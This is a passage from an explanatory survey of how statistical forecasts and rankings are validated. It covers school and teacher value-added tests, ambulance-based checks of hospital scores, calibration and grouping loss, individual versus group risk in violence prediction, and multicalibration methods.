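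Lotteries also improve the estimates for schools that don't hold them. Some children who lose a lottery elsewhere end up at these schools, and their scores provide information about the schools. The lotteries also indicate how far to trust conventional estimates in general, but using them this way assumes that biases follow the same distribution at schools with and without lotteries. The researchers couldn't check that directly, but among schools with lotteries, estimated bias was unrelated to how oversubscribed a school was.

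The hybrid estimates had about 30% lower mean squared error in the simulations, and they increased the average gain from a closure from 0.24 to 0.32. They also passed the omnibus test, but passing is weak evidence because the researchers had used the same lotteries to build the estimates.

Later work removed most of the bias from the value-added model itself. Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2024), in *Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries*, studied Denver and New York City, where a central algorithm assigns students to schools. They calculated each applicant's chance of a place at each school, which depends on the schools the family listed and the child's priority at each. Controlling for these chances means comparing children whose families made similar choices, which may reflect things that school records miss. Models with this control and earlier test scores passed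 the lottery tests in both cities. They also appeared reliable for New York high schools' effects on SAT scores, even though the SAT, a college admissions exam, is quite different from the earlier tests used as controls.

### The dispute over teachers

Schools seldom assign children to teachers at random, and the few experiments have been too small to give precise answers. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger describe two in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*. One assigned classes at random within 78 pairs of teachers, and the other involved 1,591 teachers in six districts. Neither detected bias in value-added estimates, but the margins of error were 35% and 20% of the predicted effect.

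Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, got a more precise answer from ordinary staff changes, using about 18 million test scores from New York City. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes, and one teacher leaves. If the replacement's estimated effect is 0.3 higher, the grade's average score should rise by 0.1. They compared whole grades because principals may give certain teachers the stronger students. They estimated each teacher's effect from other years' scores, not the scores they were predicting. The forecast coefficient was 0.974, with a standard error of 0.033.

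Unlike a lottery, this design assumes that when a grade gains a better teacher, it does not also gain better students.

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and found a coefficient of 1.03. He then ran a placebo test, replacing each student's score with the previous year's score, which the new teacher should not have affected. The coefficient should have been about 0 but was 0.14, because grades that gained higher-rated teachers had also gained better-prepared students.

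Rothstein traced much of the problem to missing data. The New York analysis had generally dropped teachers who appeared in only one year, along with their classes, because those teachers had no estimates from other years. The remaining classes no longer represented the whole grade, so how principals distributed students could again affect the result. When Rothstein included every class and adjusted for students' preparation, he got a coefficient of about 0.85.

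Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) replied, in a paper also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, that the placebo test can fail even when the design is sound. Past test scores help determine both a teacher's estimated effect and the placebo outcome, so a good year for a school can raise both. They reproduced Rothstein's findings in simulated data that satisfied all their assumptions. When they excluded New York teachers who had taught the same students the year before, the placebo coefficient fell from 0.17 to a statistically insignificant 0.05, and the main result barely changed. They also objected that Rothstein had assigned an average rating to teachers with missing estimates, which pushes the forecast coefficient down if good teachers cluster in the same schools.

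Rothstein also ran a placebo test based only on characteristics such as race and eligibility for free lunch. It failed too, though with a coefficient of only 0.035, and shared test scores can't explain that failure. The failure disappeared when he included every class, which supports his explanation that the missing classes caused it. Chetty and colleagues reported no such failure in New York, where they used parents' income and other family characteristics.

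The Los Angeles study by Bacher-Hicks and colleagues, which covered more than 58,000 teachers, supports the New York team. It found no detectable bias, with a margin of error of 9%, and the result held under different ways of handling missing estimates. The placebo test failed there too, but the way it failed suggested that shared data was the cause.

The two sides' estimates of the coefficient are closer than their conclusions suggest, ranging from 0.86 to 0.96 by Chetty and colleagues' account. The difference is minor for a district that wants to know how much students would gain, on average, from a policy of retaining highly rated teachers.

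Rothstein calculates that with a coefficient of 0.85, more than a quarter of the teachers rated in the bottom tenth would not belong there, even with unlimited data on each teacher. That figure assumes that a teacher's bias is unrelated to her true effect. If the model tends to overrate weak teachers and underrate strong ones, as one study of North Carolina found, the share rises to more than a third.

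Chetty and colleagues originally argued that large individual errors were unlikely when the coefficient was 1, because the errors would have to offset the true differences exactly, a "knife-edge" case. But a real test can't distinguish a coefficient of exactly 1 from one close to it, and a rough offset was enough to give the Boston gains model a coefficient of 0.95 despite large biases. In their reply, Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that the staff-switching design does not itself estimate the bias for individual teachers, and that this bias could be larger than Rothstein suggests even if the forecast coefficient is closer to 1.

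### Ambulances as a lottery for hospitals

The choice of ambulance in an emergency can be close to random. Many American areas have several ambulance companies, and which one answers a call often depends on whose turn it is or which vehicle is free. The companies also favour different hospitals. In one New York study, patients who lived in the same postal code as a public hospital went there 64% of the time in a fire department ambulance, but 29% in a private one.

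Doyle, Graves and Gruber (2019), in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, used this variation to test Medicare's hospital scores. They studied 546,700 emergency admissions for 29 conditions that leave patients little choice about going to hospital, such as strokes and hip fractures. They compared patients from the same postal code whose ambulance companies tended to use different hospitals. These patients had similar ages and recorded illnesses, as expected if assignment was close to random.

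The hospital scores did predict survival. Going to a hospital whose published 30-day death rate was 2.6 percentage points higher raised a patient's risk of dying within 30 days by 2.1 points, from an average of 17%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a forecast coefficient of about 0.8. Its standard error is about 0.3, so the result is consistent with 1 but also with a much weaker relationship. The comparison is also inexact, because the published rates cover only heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, while the test covered many other emergencies.

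Other hospital scores also predicted patient outcomes. Hospitals that scored 10 points higher on providing recommended treatments had one-year death rates 3.8 points lower. A hospital's readmission score predicted whether a patient would be readmitted, but not whether they would survive the year.

The main threat to these results is that ambulance companies may affect survival in ways other than the choice of hospital. Companies that used different hospitals also differed somewhat in how often they provided advanced life support. Doyle and colleagues adjusted for this. Their earlier work had also found that the assigned company affected deaths over longer periods but not on the first day, which suggests that the effect came from the hospital more than the ambulance.

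The ambulance test supports the claim that emergency patients do better, on average, at hospitals with better scores. It doesn't show that any particular hospital's score is right, because Doyle and colleagues estimated one overall relationship across hospitals, whereas the Boston researchers had checked each lottery separately. Doyle and colleagues also excluded hospitals with fewer than 30 cases in their 20% sample of Medicare patients, so the result offers little reassurance about the smallest hospitals, where the Medicare matched test had found death rates far above the model's estimates.

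Peter Hull, one of the Boston researchers, has used ambulance assignments to estimate each hospital's quality. With thousands of hospitals, the individual estimates are too noisy to use alone, so Hull combines them with conventional estimates. That requires assumptions about how quality varies between hospitals, and an assumption of this kind had caused errors in Medicare's model at small hospitals.

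## Mathematical results: what a passed group test implies about one case

The Boston researchers could tell that their model was wrong about particular schools because each school's lottery had many applicants. When every case has only one outcome, errors like these can be impossible to detect.

Suppose a forecaster gives every patient in a large population a 20% risk of dying within a year, when half of the patients have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk. About 200 of every 1,000 patients die, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points for every patient.

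The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, puts a price on this. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), squares it, and averages over all cases, so lower is better. If the stated risk is s and the true risk is q, the expected score is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = q(1 − q) + (s − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the score that even a perfect forecaster would get, because outcomes are uncertain. The other term is the penalty for stating the wrong risk.

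| Patients | Perfect forecaster | Forecaster who always says 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0700 | 0.0225 |
| True risk 35% | 0.2275 | 0.2500 | 0.0225 |
| All | 0.1375 | 0.1600 | 0.0225 |

The gap of 0.0225 is 0.15 squared, which is the variance of true risk among patients who received the same risk estimate. Statisticians call it the grouping loss. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits Kull and Flach with identifying it.

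### Why a calibration plot cannot show grouping loss

Let S be the stated risk, Q the true risk, and C the average true risk among all cases with the same S. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

E[(Y − S)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(Q − C)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

These are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the unavoidable uncertainty. In the example they are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1375.

A calibration plot compares S with an estimate of C, so it shows only the calibration loss. Here the plot would have a single point, at 20% stated and 20% observed, and the point would be in the same place if every patient's risk really were 20%. The Brier score would be 0.16 in that case too. Recalibration wouldn't change the forecasts, because it replaces S with C, and they are already equal.

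Checking accuracy as well doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond calibration* (2022) constructs a calibrated classifier that scores every case either 0.2 or 0.7. Each score is on the same side of the decision threshold as the true probability, so no classifier could make better yes-or-no decisions at that threshold, yet every score is wrong. The harm from wrong scores depends on the threshold. If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 50%, the forecaster who always says 20% leads them to the right decision for everyone. If they treat above 25%, they will miss the half of patients whose risk is 35%.

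A tester can detect some of the grouping loss by dividing cases that received the same score into subgroups. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) describes how to estimate a lower bound on the loss from the differences between subgroups. Suppose a characteristic in the patients' records divides them into two equal groups, one with 80% high-risk patients and the other with 20%. The death rates will be 29% and 11%, each 9 points from the forecast, so the grouping loss is at least 0.0081, about a third of its true value. To detect the rest, the tester needs a characteristic that better separates high-risk from low-risk patients.

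Reporting only the most likely diagnosis, as many medical AI systems do, creates more grouping loss. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, describe two hypothetical patients for whom a model gives the same leading diagnosis a 70% probability. That diagnosis carries a 1% risk of a bad outcome. For one patient, the model assigns the remaining 30% to a condition with a 2% risk, so her overall risk is 1.3%. For the other, it assigns the 30% to a condition with a 90% risk, so her overall risk is 27.7%. A risk estimate based only on the label can match the average risk among patients who receive that label, but it can't distinguish these two patients.

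Calibration puts some limit on individual errors. If a forecaster is calibrated at 1%, at most one in fifty patients given that estimate can have a true risk of 50% or more, because a larger share would push the group's average true risk above 1%. At a stated risk of 20%, up to two in five could have a true risk that high. A calibrated low estimate is therefore fairly reassuring for most patients who receive it, though it doesn't identify the exceptions.

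### No finite test can certify the individual forecasts

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove that no test can find the errors a calibration plot misses without further assumptions. Their result covers any rule that takes a fixed forecaster and a finite set of data and returns pass or fail. It assumes that no input ever repeats, as when each patient's record is unique. Whatever the probability that the forecaster passes the test, there is a possible world in which its forecasts are badly wrong for every case and it passes with at least the same probability.

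The proof starts with a forecaster who predicts each patient's blood pressure tomorrow by giving the correct probability for each part of a range of possible readings. A test passes this forecaster 95% of the time.

In a "frozen" world, every possible patient is certain to have one particular reading, drawn from her original range and fixed permanently. A tester sees each sampled patient only once. Averaged over all the ways of freezing the readings, the tester's data are distributed exactly as they were in the original world, so the test's average pass rate must also be 95%. At least one frozen world therefore has a pass rate of at least 95%. In that world every forecast is badly wrong, because it spreads its probability over a range when the reading is already certain.

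The theorem means that passing the test can't rule out the frozen world, however large the data set. It doesn't imply that any actual forecaster is wrong, and in this example the forecasts were right to begin with.

Zhao and colleagues similarly prove that a forecaster can pass a test in a frozen world while being badly miscalibrated for a group that contains at least half of all cases, such as the patients whose fixed reading is above the middle of their forecast range. So no test can certify calibration in every large group at once. This is one reason multicalibration requires calibration only within a specified collection of groups.

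One proposed solution is to randomize the forecasts. A randomized forecaster might put a patient's median reading too high on one occasion and too low on another, in the right proportions, and a tester can verify a condition that guarantees this. The guarantee is limited, because a forecaster can meet it trivially with forecasts too vague to be useful, and it no longer holds if several forecasts for the same patient are averaged.

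### The same limit for yes-or-no outcomes

Zhao and colleagues state their theorem for numerical outcomes and leave yes-or-no outcomes to future work, but the freezing argument also works for yes-or-no outcomes. If each patient's death or survival is fixed in advance, a forecast of 20% is wrong by 20 points for every patient who survives and by 80 points for every patient who dies, although the data look the same as before.

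Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a matching result about margins of error. She considers procedures that give each new patient an interval for their risk and guarantee that 90% of the intervals will contain the true risk, however risk depends on patients' characteristics. The guarantee must also hold in the frozen worlds, where the true risk is always 0 or 1. Such a procedure can't distinguish frozen worlds from others, so, as Barber shows, its intervals must contain the patient's actual outcome, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

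Suppose every patient's risk really is 20%. Then the outcome is 0 for 80% of patients and 1 for 20%, so

0.8 × (share of intervals that contain 0) + 0.2 × (share that contain 1) ≥ 0.9

Even if every interval contains 0, at least half of them must also contain 1, which means they run all the way from 0% to 100%. Barber calculates the shortest possible average length exactly. If everyone has the same risk t, no more than 50%, and the intervals may miss with probability α, where α is less than t, the average length is at least

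1 − α / (2t)

With 90% intervals and a risk of 20%, that is 75 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of patients, so collecting data on more patients doesn't help.

### Which assumptions would help, and what they cost

In the frozen worlds, two patients with nearly identical records can have opposite outcomes, both certain in advance, and nothing in the records explains the difference. Most doctors would reject this possibility and assume that similar patients have similar risks. If that assumption holds, a tester can estimate one patient's risk from the outcomes of others like her.

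Relying on this assumption, which mathematicians call smoothness, requires more data as the records become more detailed, because patients who are similar in every respect become harder to find. Barber gives the rates at which the error shrinks under different assumptions. With d characteristics and n patients, the error of a standard method that averages over each patient's nearest neighbours shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)) if risk can't jump suddenly between similar patients. If risk also has no sharp bends, the rate improves to n^(−2/(4+d)). If the tester knows the formula for risk and only needs to estimate its weights, as in a correct logistic regression with few characteristics, the rate is n^(−1/2). The table converts these rates into the amount of data needed to halve the error.

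| Assumption about risk | 1 characteristic | 10 characteristics | 20 characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sudden jumps | 8 times as much | 4,096 times | about 4.2 million times |
| No sudden jumps or sharp bends | 6 times | 128 times | 4,096 times |
| Known formula | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |

Assuming that the formula for risk is known takes for granted most of what the test was supposed to check, and the assumed formula can be wrong. Medicare's model of heart-attack deaths, for example, was a logistic regression with the wrong formula for small hospitals. Smoothness is also usually hard to verify, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

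Another option is to sort patients into a few categories instead of using their unique records. Inputs then repeat, and the death rate in each category is easy to estimate. Barber calls the average gap between a patient's own risk and the average in her category the "blur". In the opening example, the blur is 15 points. An interval for the category's death rate is a good interval for the patient only if the blur is small, and we can't confirm that from the data without an assumption like smoothness.

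### Is there an individual risk to be wrong about?

The opening example assumed that each patient has a true risk of 5% or 35%. Dawid doubts that such true risks exist. He considers Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. One measure of Karl's risk of failing is how often he fails other exams, and another is how often other students fail this one. A third is how often he would fail this exam if he could retake it indefinitely. The three will usually differ, though each is a reasonable measure of his risk. Even the third has a problem, because failing may damage Karl's confidence and make him more likely to fail again. His long-run failure rate would then depend partly on how his early attempts happened to turn out.

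Dawid instead starts with the forecasts and asks which ones can pass the tests. Suppose two forecasters have the same information about each case, and each is calibrated within every group definable from that information alone, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain. Dawid cites his 1982 theorem that the difference between their forecasts must then shrink to zero as the cases accumulate. Enough group tests therefore almost determine the individual forecasts.

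The theorem describes an infinite sequence of cases, and a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so the theorem cannot determine the right forecast for a particular patient. There is also no general method for producing forecasts that are sure to pass.

The right forecasts also depend on the information available. In the opening example, a forecaster who cannot tell the patients apart should say 20% for everyone, while one with a blood test that separates the two halves should say 5% for one half and 35% for the other. Both can pass every test that their own information allows, and the better-informed forecasts still average 20%. A more advanced blood test might split the 35% group again. On this view, the "true risk" in the example means the risk given the first blood test, and the grouping loss measures how much a forecaster could gain from better information.

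Dawid applies this to Cain, a prisoner being considered for parole. Dawid would estimate the chance that Cain will commit a violent act by deciding what odds he would accept on it, given everything he knows about Cain and people like him. He argues that the parole board has reason to care about these odds because it can check his forecasts for many prisoners against what happened. If his forecasts have passed enough tests, other forecasters with the same information who also pass should reach similar numbers. Dawid therefore thinks the board may have "limited confidence" in his figure for Cain.

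As Dawid says, this defence is an argument by analogy. The theorem requires success in every group that the information can define, while a real forecaster passes a finite number of tests on finite data. Two models can both do that and still disagree about Cain. Dawid adds that using more details about Cain could make the forecast more specific to him but harder to validate, so a court might prefer one based on a few simple characteristics.

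### Which group's frequency applies to her?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the inference from a group's frequency to a person's chance. She disputes the common fairness argument that if a risk score is calibrated separately for Black and white defendants, a given score "means the same thing" for both, so a judge can take it at face value.

Hu replies that this runs into the reference-class problem, because every defendant belongs to many groups. Suppose 20% of the women with a certain score reoffend, and so do 20% of the men. Among women under 25 with that score the figure is 8%, and among women with an earlier conviction it is 31%. If a judge is assessing a 22-year-old woman with an earlier conviction, the score's calibration for women gives the judge no reason to use 20% instead of 8% or 31%. Hu says that adding the words "on average" doesn't help,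 because doing so still assumes that women are the right group to average over.

She adds that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group, because one can always define a group that contains just the people the predictor got wrong. This point has limited force against Dawid, because his tests use only groups that the forecaster could have identified beforehand. Nobody can pick out the group of people the predictor got wrong until the outcomes are known, so an imperfect forecaster can pass all of Dawid's tests.

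The 22-year-old is a harder case for Dawid because her age and record are known in advance. He would say that a forecaster who has this information should use it, and that a score that ignores it is valid only relative to the more limited information it uses. So he largely agrees with Hu that calibration among women doesn't settle this woman's chance. Under his rule, the judge should use the most detailed information available, but this leads to smaller and smaller groups, until there are too few women like her to test the result.

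### The margin of error for one offender

A long dispute in forensic psychology shows how easily these ideas get confused. Courts and parole boards use statistical scales to estimate the chance that an offender will be violent again. One scale, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) describes data on 608 violent offenders scored on this scale, 192 of whom committed another violent act during the follow-up. The fifth category contained 116 offenders, and 35% of them were violent again.

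In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that such figures say almost nothing about an individual. They used a standard formula for the margin of error of a proportion, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927. If θ is the observed proportion among n people, the 95% interval is

[θ + z²/2n ± z √(θ(1 − θ)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With n = 116 and θ = 0.35, Hart and his colleagues reported a group margin of error from 27% to 44%. For an individual, they kept θ at 0.35 and set n to 1, which gives an interval from 3% to 91%. They found similarly wide intervals in every category and concluded that the results for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

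Imrey and Dawid reply that the calculation with n = 1 is meaningless. It assumes that 35% of a sample of one man reoffended, but the proportion in such a sample can only be 0% or 100%. Even with those values, if a man's true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains it only 80% of the time. Above all, whatever the value of n, the formula gives an interval for the average risk in the group from which the sample came, not for one member's own risk.

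They also explain why no formula could have worked with these data. One outcome per man contains no information about how much risk varies within a category. As with the frozen worlds, the data would look the same whether every man in a category had a 60% risk, or 60% were certain to be violent again and 40% were certain not to be. For example, if researchers draw two men at random, the chance that both are violent again is 36% in either case.

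Repeated outcomes would distinguish men with certain fates from men with a steady 60% risk. If researchers could observe each man over five separate periods, a man with a certain fate would have the same outcome all five times, while a man with a steady 60% risk would have only about a 9% chance of that. Doctors can collect such data on migraines or epileptic seizures, and with enough of it they can estimate a patient's own risk directly. Parole boards can't collect it because they can't release the same man five times.

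Imrey and Dawid therefore distinguish individual risk from what they call individualized risk, the average risk among people who share the man's score. The scale estimates only the individualized risk, and larger samples make that estimate more precise. In 2013, Hart and Cooke fitted a regression model to data on 90 sex offenders and again found wide, overlapping intervals. According to Imrey and Dawid, these intervals are valid for the average risk of men with a given score. They provide little information about how much risk differs among men with the same score.

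Barber's theorem suggests that Hart and his colleagues were closer to the truth than their formula justified. If every man in the fifth category had a risk of exactly 35%, 95% intervals that were guaranteed to work without assumptions would have to be at least 93 percentage points wide on average. Theirs was 88 points wide. Researchers can learn very little from the data about how far one man's risk might be from his category's average. But the same is true of every method that learns from one outcome per person, including a psychiatrist's experience with past patients, so it isn't a reason to prefer unaided judgment to the scale.

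It also doesn't make the group's figure useless for a decision about one man. *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) illustrates this with nine jars of pennies and numbers like those from the violence scale. Two sisters bet on whether the next penny from a jar was minted in Denver. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one of them estimates that 17% of its pennies are from Denver. She should then be willing to buy or sell, for 17 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny is from Denver, and she would be foolish to say that she had learned nothing about a single draw.

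Every penny in the jar already has its mint mark, so the outcomes are fixed and each penny's individual risk is either 0 or 1. An estimate of 17% is therefore wrong for every penny, though it is still the best estimate for someone who can't see the penny.

The analogy depends on the blind draw. If an offender in the fifth category has been paralysed by a stroke since his assessment, he is not a random draw from that category, and a parole board that knows about the stroke shouldn't use the 35% figure. Mossman notes that the creators of some of these scales advise evaluators to accept the estimates without allowing for other factors that clearly affect risk.

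## Testing within many overlapping groups

Testing smaller groups can reveal errors that cancel out within a larger group. It can also reveal large errors that affect few people, which an overall average can hide. Gopalan and Hu give the example of patients with an unusual medical history. If these patients make up 2% of the population and the model underestimates their risk by 20 percentage points, the error lowers the overall average prediction by only 0.4 points.

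In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) turned this remedy into a formal requirement called multicalibration. They wanted to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration permits. For example, a lender's model might give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. That estimate could be right on average and still lead the lender to reject members who would repay.

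Multicalibration starts with a collection C of groups, which may overlap. A model is multicalibrated on C, with tolerance α, if for every group S in C and every forecast value v,

|E[y | x is in S and p(x) = v] − v| ≤ α

The definition requires that, among the members of any listed group who receive a given forecast, the outcome occurs about as often as the forecast implies. It allows exceptions for up to a share α of each group, since some forecast values are too rare to check. A weaker condition, multi-accuracy, requires only that the average forecast in each group match the average outcome.

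The collection can be very large. With 100 yes-or-no characteristics, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four of them. But as in Dawid's tests, the groups must be identifiable before the outcomes are known.

### Correcting one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces multicalibrated forecasts. It divides the probability scale into narrow ranges and looks for a group and a range in which the average forecast differs from the average outcome by more than the tolerance. It shifts all of that group's forecasts in that range by the difference, then repeats the search until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

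Suppose there are four kinds of patient, in equal numbers, and the model starts by giving everyone a 20% risk. The collection of groups contains the whole population and two overlapping groups, the over-75s and diabetics. This example leaves out chance variation to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Patients | Death rate (%) | Starting forecast | After checking over-75s | After checking diabetics | After checking everyone |
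|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75, diabetic | 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Over 75, not diabetic | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Younger, diabetic | 15 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Younger, not diabetic | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Mean squared error (squared points) | | 162.5 | 112.5 | 81.25 | 0 |

The over-75s have an average death rate of 30%, so the algorithm raises their forecasts by 10 points. This makes the forecast wrong for over-75s without diabetes, for whom it had been correct. Diabetics now have two different forecasts, which the algorithm checks separately. It corrects both, because diabetics with a 30% forecast die at a rate of 40% and those with a 20% forecast die at a rate of 15%. Finally, it checks and corrects the forecasts of everyone still at 20% or 30%.

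The process has to stop because every shift reduces the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true risks, even when it makes some forecasts worse. If a cell contains a share w of all patients and its average forecast is off by d, the shift reduces the distance by at least w × d². The first shift in the table moved half the patients by 10 points, so it removed 50 squared points, or 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale. If every forecast starts at 50%, the distance is at most 0.25 on that scale. If the algorithm corrects only errors of at least 5 points in cells with at least 1% of patients, each shift removes at least 0.000025, so it makes at most 10,000 shifts.

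The forecasts in the example all end up correct because the shifts happen to separate all four kinds of patient. Suppose instead that the death rate is 35% for patients who belong to both groups or neither, and 5% for those who belong to just one, while the over-75s, diabetics and the whole population each have a death rate of 20%. If every patient's forecast is 20%, the algorithm finds nothing to correct, even though every forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points. It would detect the errors if someone added "diabetics over 75" to the collection of groups, but it doesn't add groups itself.

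### How much data the tests need

Testing smaller groups takes more data overall, because each group needs enough cases of its own. With 250 cases at a stated risk of 20%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so a 5-point difference between the observed and stated rates is just large enough to be statistically significant. If the true error is 5 points, the test will miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 500 cases.

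Those cases must all come from the same group and the same range of forecasts. If a group makes up 1% of patients and a tenth of its members have forecasts near 20%, a tester needs 250,000 records to find 250 such cases.

Testing many cells also produces false alarms. At the usual threshold, a perfect model would fail about 50 of 1,000 tests. Limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of cases needed per cell from 250 to about 1,050. With a million cells, each needs about 1,900 cases. The number of groups therefore matters much less than the size of the smallest one.

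The correction algorithm's earlier shifts determine which cells it checks next, so if it keeps reusing the same records, it can start fitting their chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the answers the algorithm gets from the data, a technique borrowed from data privacy. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, summarize later findings on how much data correction requires. Standard methods need an amount proportional to at least 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerated error, and the best possible methods need 1/ε³. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes at least eight times as much data.

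### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dwork and colleagues approach the problem from the tester's side. Imagine a medical board that receives patients' files. Each file records whether the patient survived for five years, but the outcome is either the real one or a simulated one, drawn at random with the probability the model gave. The forecasts satisfy outcome indistinguishability if no test in a specified set can tell the two kinds of file apart. Formally, for every test A in the set,

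|Pr(A accepts a file with a real outcome) − Pr(A accepts a file with a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

For the patients in the table above, one possible test accepts a file if the patient was over 75 and died. It accepts 15% of the real files, since half the patients are over 75 and 30% of those die. It accepts 10% of the files simulated from the starting forecasts, so those forecasts fail if ε is below 5 percentage points.

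Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access for the board:

| What the board sees | What passing requires |
|---|---|
| Each patient's file and outcome | Equivalent to multi-accuracy |
| Also the model's forecast for that patient | Equivalent to multicalibration |
| Also the model's forecasts for any other patients it asks about | More than multicalibration |
| Also the model's code | The most demanding level |

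The equivalences hold for closely matched sets of tests and groups. At the first two levels, a model can pass while being only moderately more complex than the tests, however complicated the real world is. At the third level, the board can use the model's answers to do calculations that would otherwise take it too long. Dwork and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about which calculations are hard, that passing some sets of simple tests then requires a far more complex model. They conclude that auditors of criminal risk scores should be able to query the model themselves, because a list of its past predictions supports only weaker tests.

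As Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, an incorrect model can pass even at the fourth level, in line with the earlier results on single cases.

### When two models disagree

Two models can pass the same multicalibration tests and still give the same patient quite different risks. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows that if this happens to many patients, those patients form a useful new group to test.

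If two models' risk estimates differ by more than ε for a share α of all patients, those patients form two sets: those for whom the first model gives the higher risk, and those for whom it gives the lower. At least one set contains at least α/2 of all patients. Within that set, the models' average forecasts differ by more than ε, so the actual death rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of those averages.

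For example, say the first model gives 2,000 patients an average risk of 30% and the second gives them 15%. If 560 die, or 28%, the second model is wrong by 13 points. If 450 die, or 22.5%, both are wrong by 7.5 points. The tester shifts a wrong model's forecasts for those patients by the size of its error, as in the multicalibration algorithm, and then looks for remaining disagreements. Each correction reduces the corrected model's Brier score by at least αε²/8, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models agree about nearly everyone.

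At the end, the two models' forecasts are guaranteed to differ by no more than ε for at least a share 1 − α of patients, and neither model is less accurate than when it started. With finite data, these guarantees hold with high probability. The amount of data needed does not depend on how complex the models are or how many characteristics they use. It is not much more than the tester would need to estimate the death rate in a single group containing a share α of patients. The tester can use the rival model to find the group worth checking, which is a considerable advantage over listing millions of groups in advance.

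Roth and colleagues stress that the guarantee is only that the models will agree, not that they are right. If both models start by giving everyone 20%, there is no disagreement to exploit, even if the true risks vary widely. A better-informed third model could later show that both were wrong. Comparing forecasters can reveal more than testing one alone, and it also offers some defence against forecasters who know nothing.

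The guarantee also doesn't specify which people two reconciled models will still disagree about. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who belongs to the 1% for whom the models' forecasts still differ. They can't say what his true risk is. They suggest that because there are few people like him, an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to them. This is a sensible policy, but the 1% is a share of the population that supplied the data. If people like Kasey are rare in those data but common where the model is used, there may be too many for a panel to handle.

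### Does ordinary training already achieve this?

Most models learn by minimizing their average prediction error, and in theory that might be enough to calibrate them within many overlapping groups. If a model is miscalibrated for some group, shifting the forecasts for that group would reduce its error, so a model flexible enough to make the shift hasn't yet minimized its error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument. Its result assumes idealized training, though, and as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note, it doesn't identify which network size is sufficient for which groups.

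In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) trained more than 1,000 models on five real, spreadsheet-style data sets, covering subjects such as income, credit and medical care, and ran multicalibration algorithms on them over 40,000 times. Each data set had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "married, over 60". The algorithms needed data the models had not been trained on, so the researchers held back part of each training set for them. They then compared the calibration error in the worst group with the error after ordinary training on the full set.

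For simple neural networks, multicalibration brought no reliable improvement on most of these data sets. On a medical survey, the worst group's error was 8.6 points after ordinary training, 10.4 after the original multicalibration algorithm and 7.6 after a newer one, but the margins of error were too wide to show that the newer one beat ordinary training. The exception was a set of mortgage applications, where the worst group's error fell by 3 to 7 points for several kinds of model. Models that started out poorly calibrated gained much more. Multicalibration cut the worst group's error from 28.7 points to 10.4 for naive Bayes, a crude method that treats characteristics as independent. But isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that ignores groups, cut it to 12.2.

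Multicalibration helped more with images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, for example from 7 points to 2 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. Isotonic regression sometimes did better. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it reduced the worst group's error from 6 points to 3.2, while both multicalibration algorithms reduced it to 4.3.

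The groups had little data, which partly explains these results. Hansen and colleagues used only groups that made up more than 0.5% of a data set, but in a survey of 11,000 people, a group of that size has about 55 members. At a risk of 20%, the standard error for such a group is more than 5 percentage points, so a correction is as likely to reflect noise as a real error.

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion at Meta. Their method trains decision trees on people's characteristics and the model's current forecasts to find combinations of these for which the forecasts are off, so nobody has to list the groups. It then corrects the forecasts and repeats the process until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

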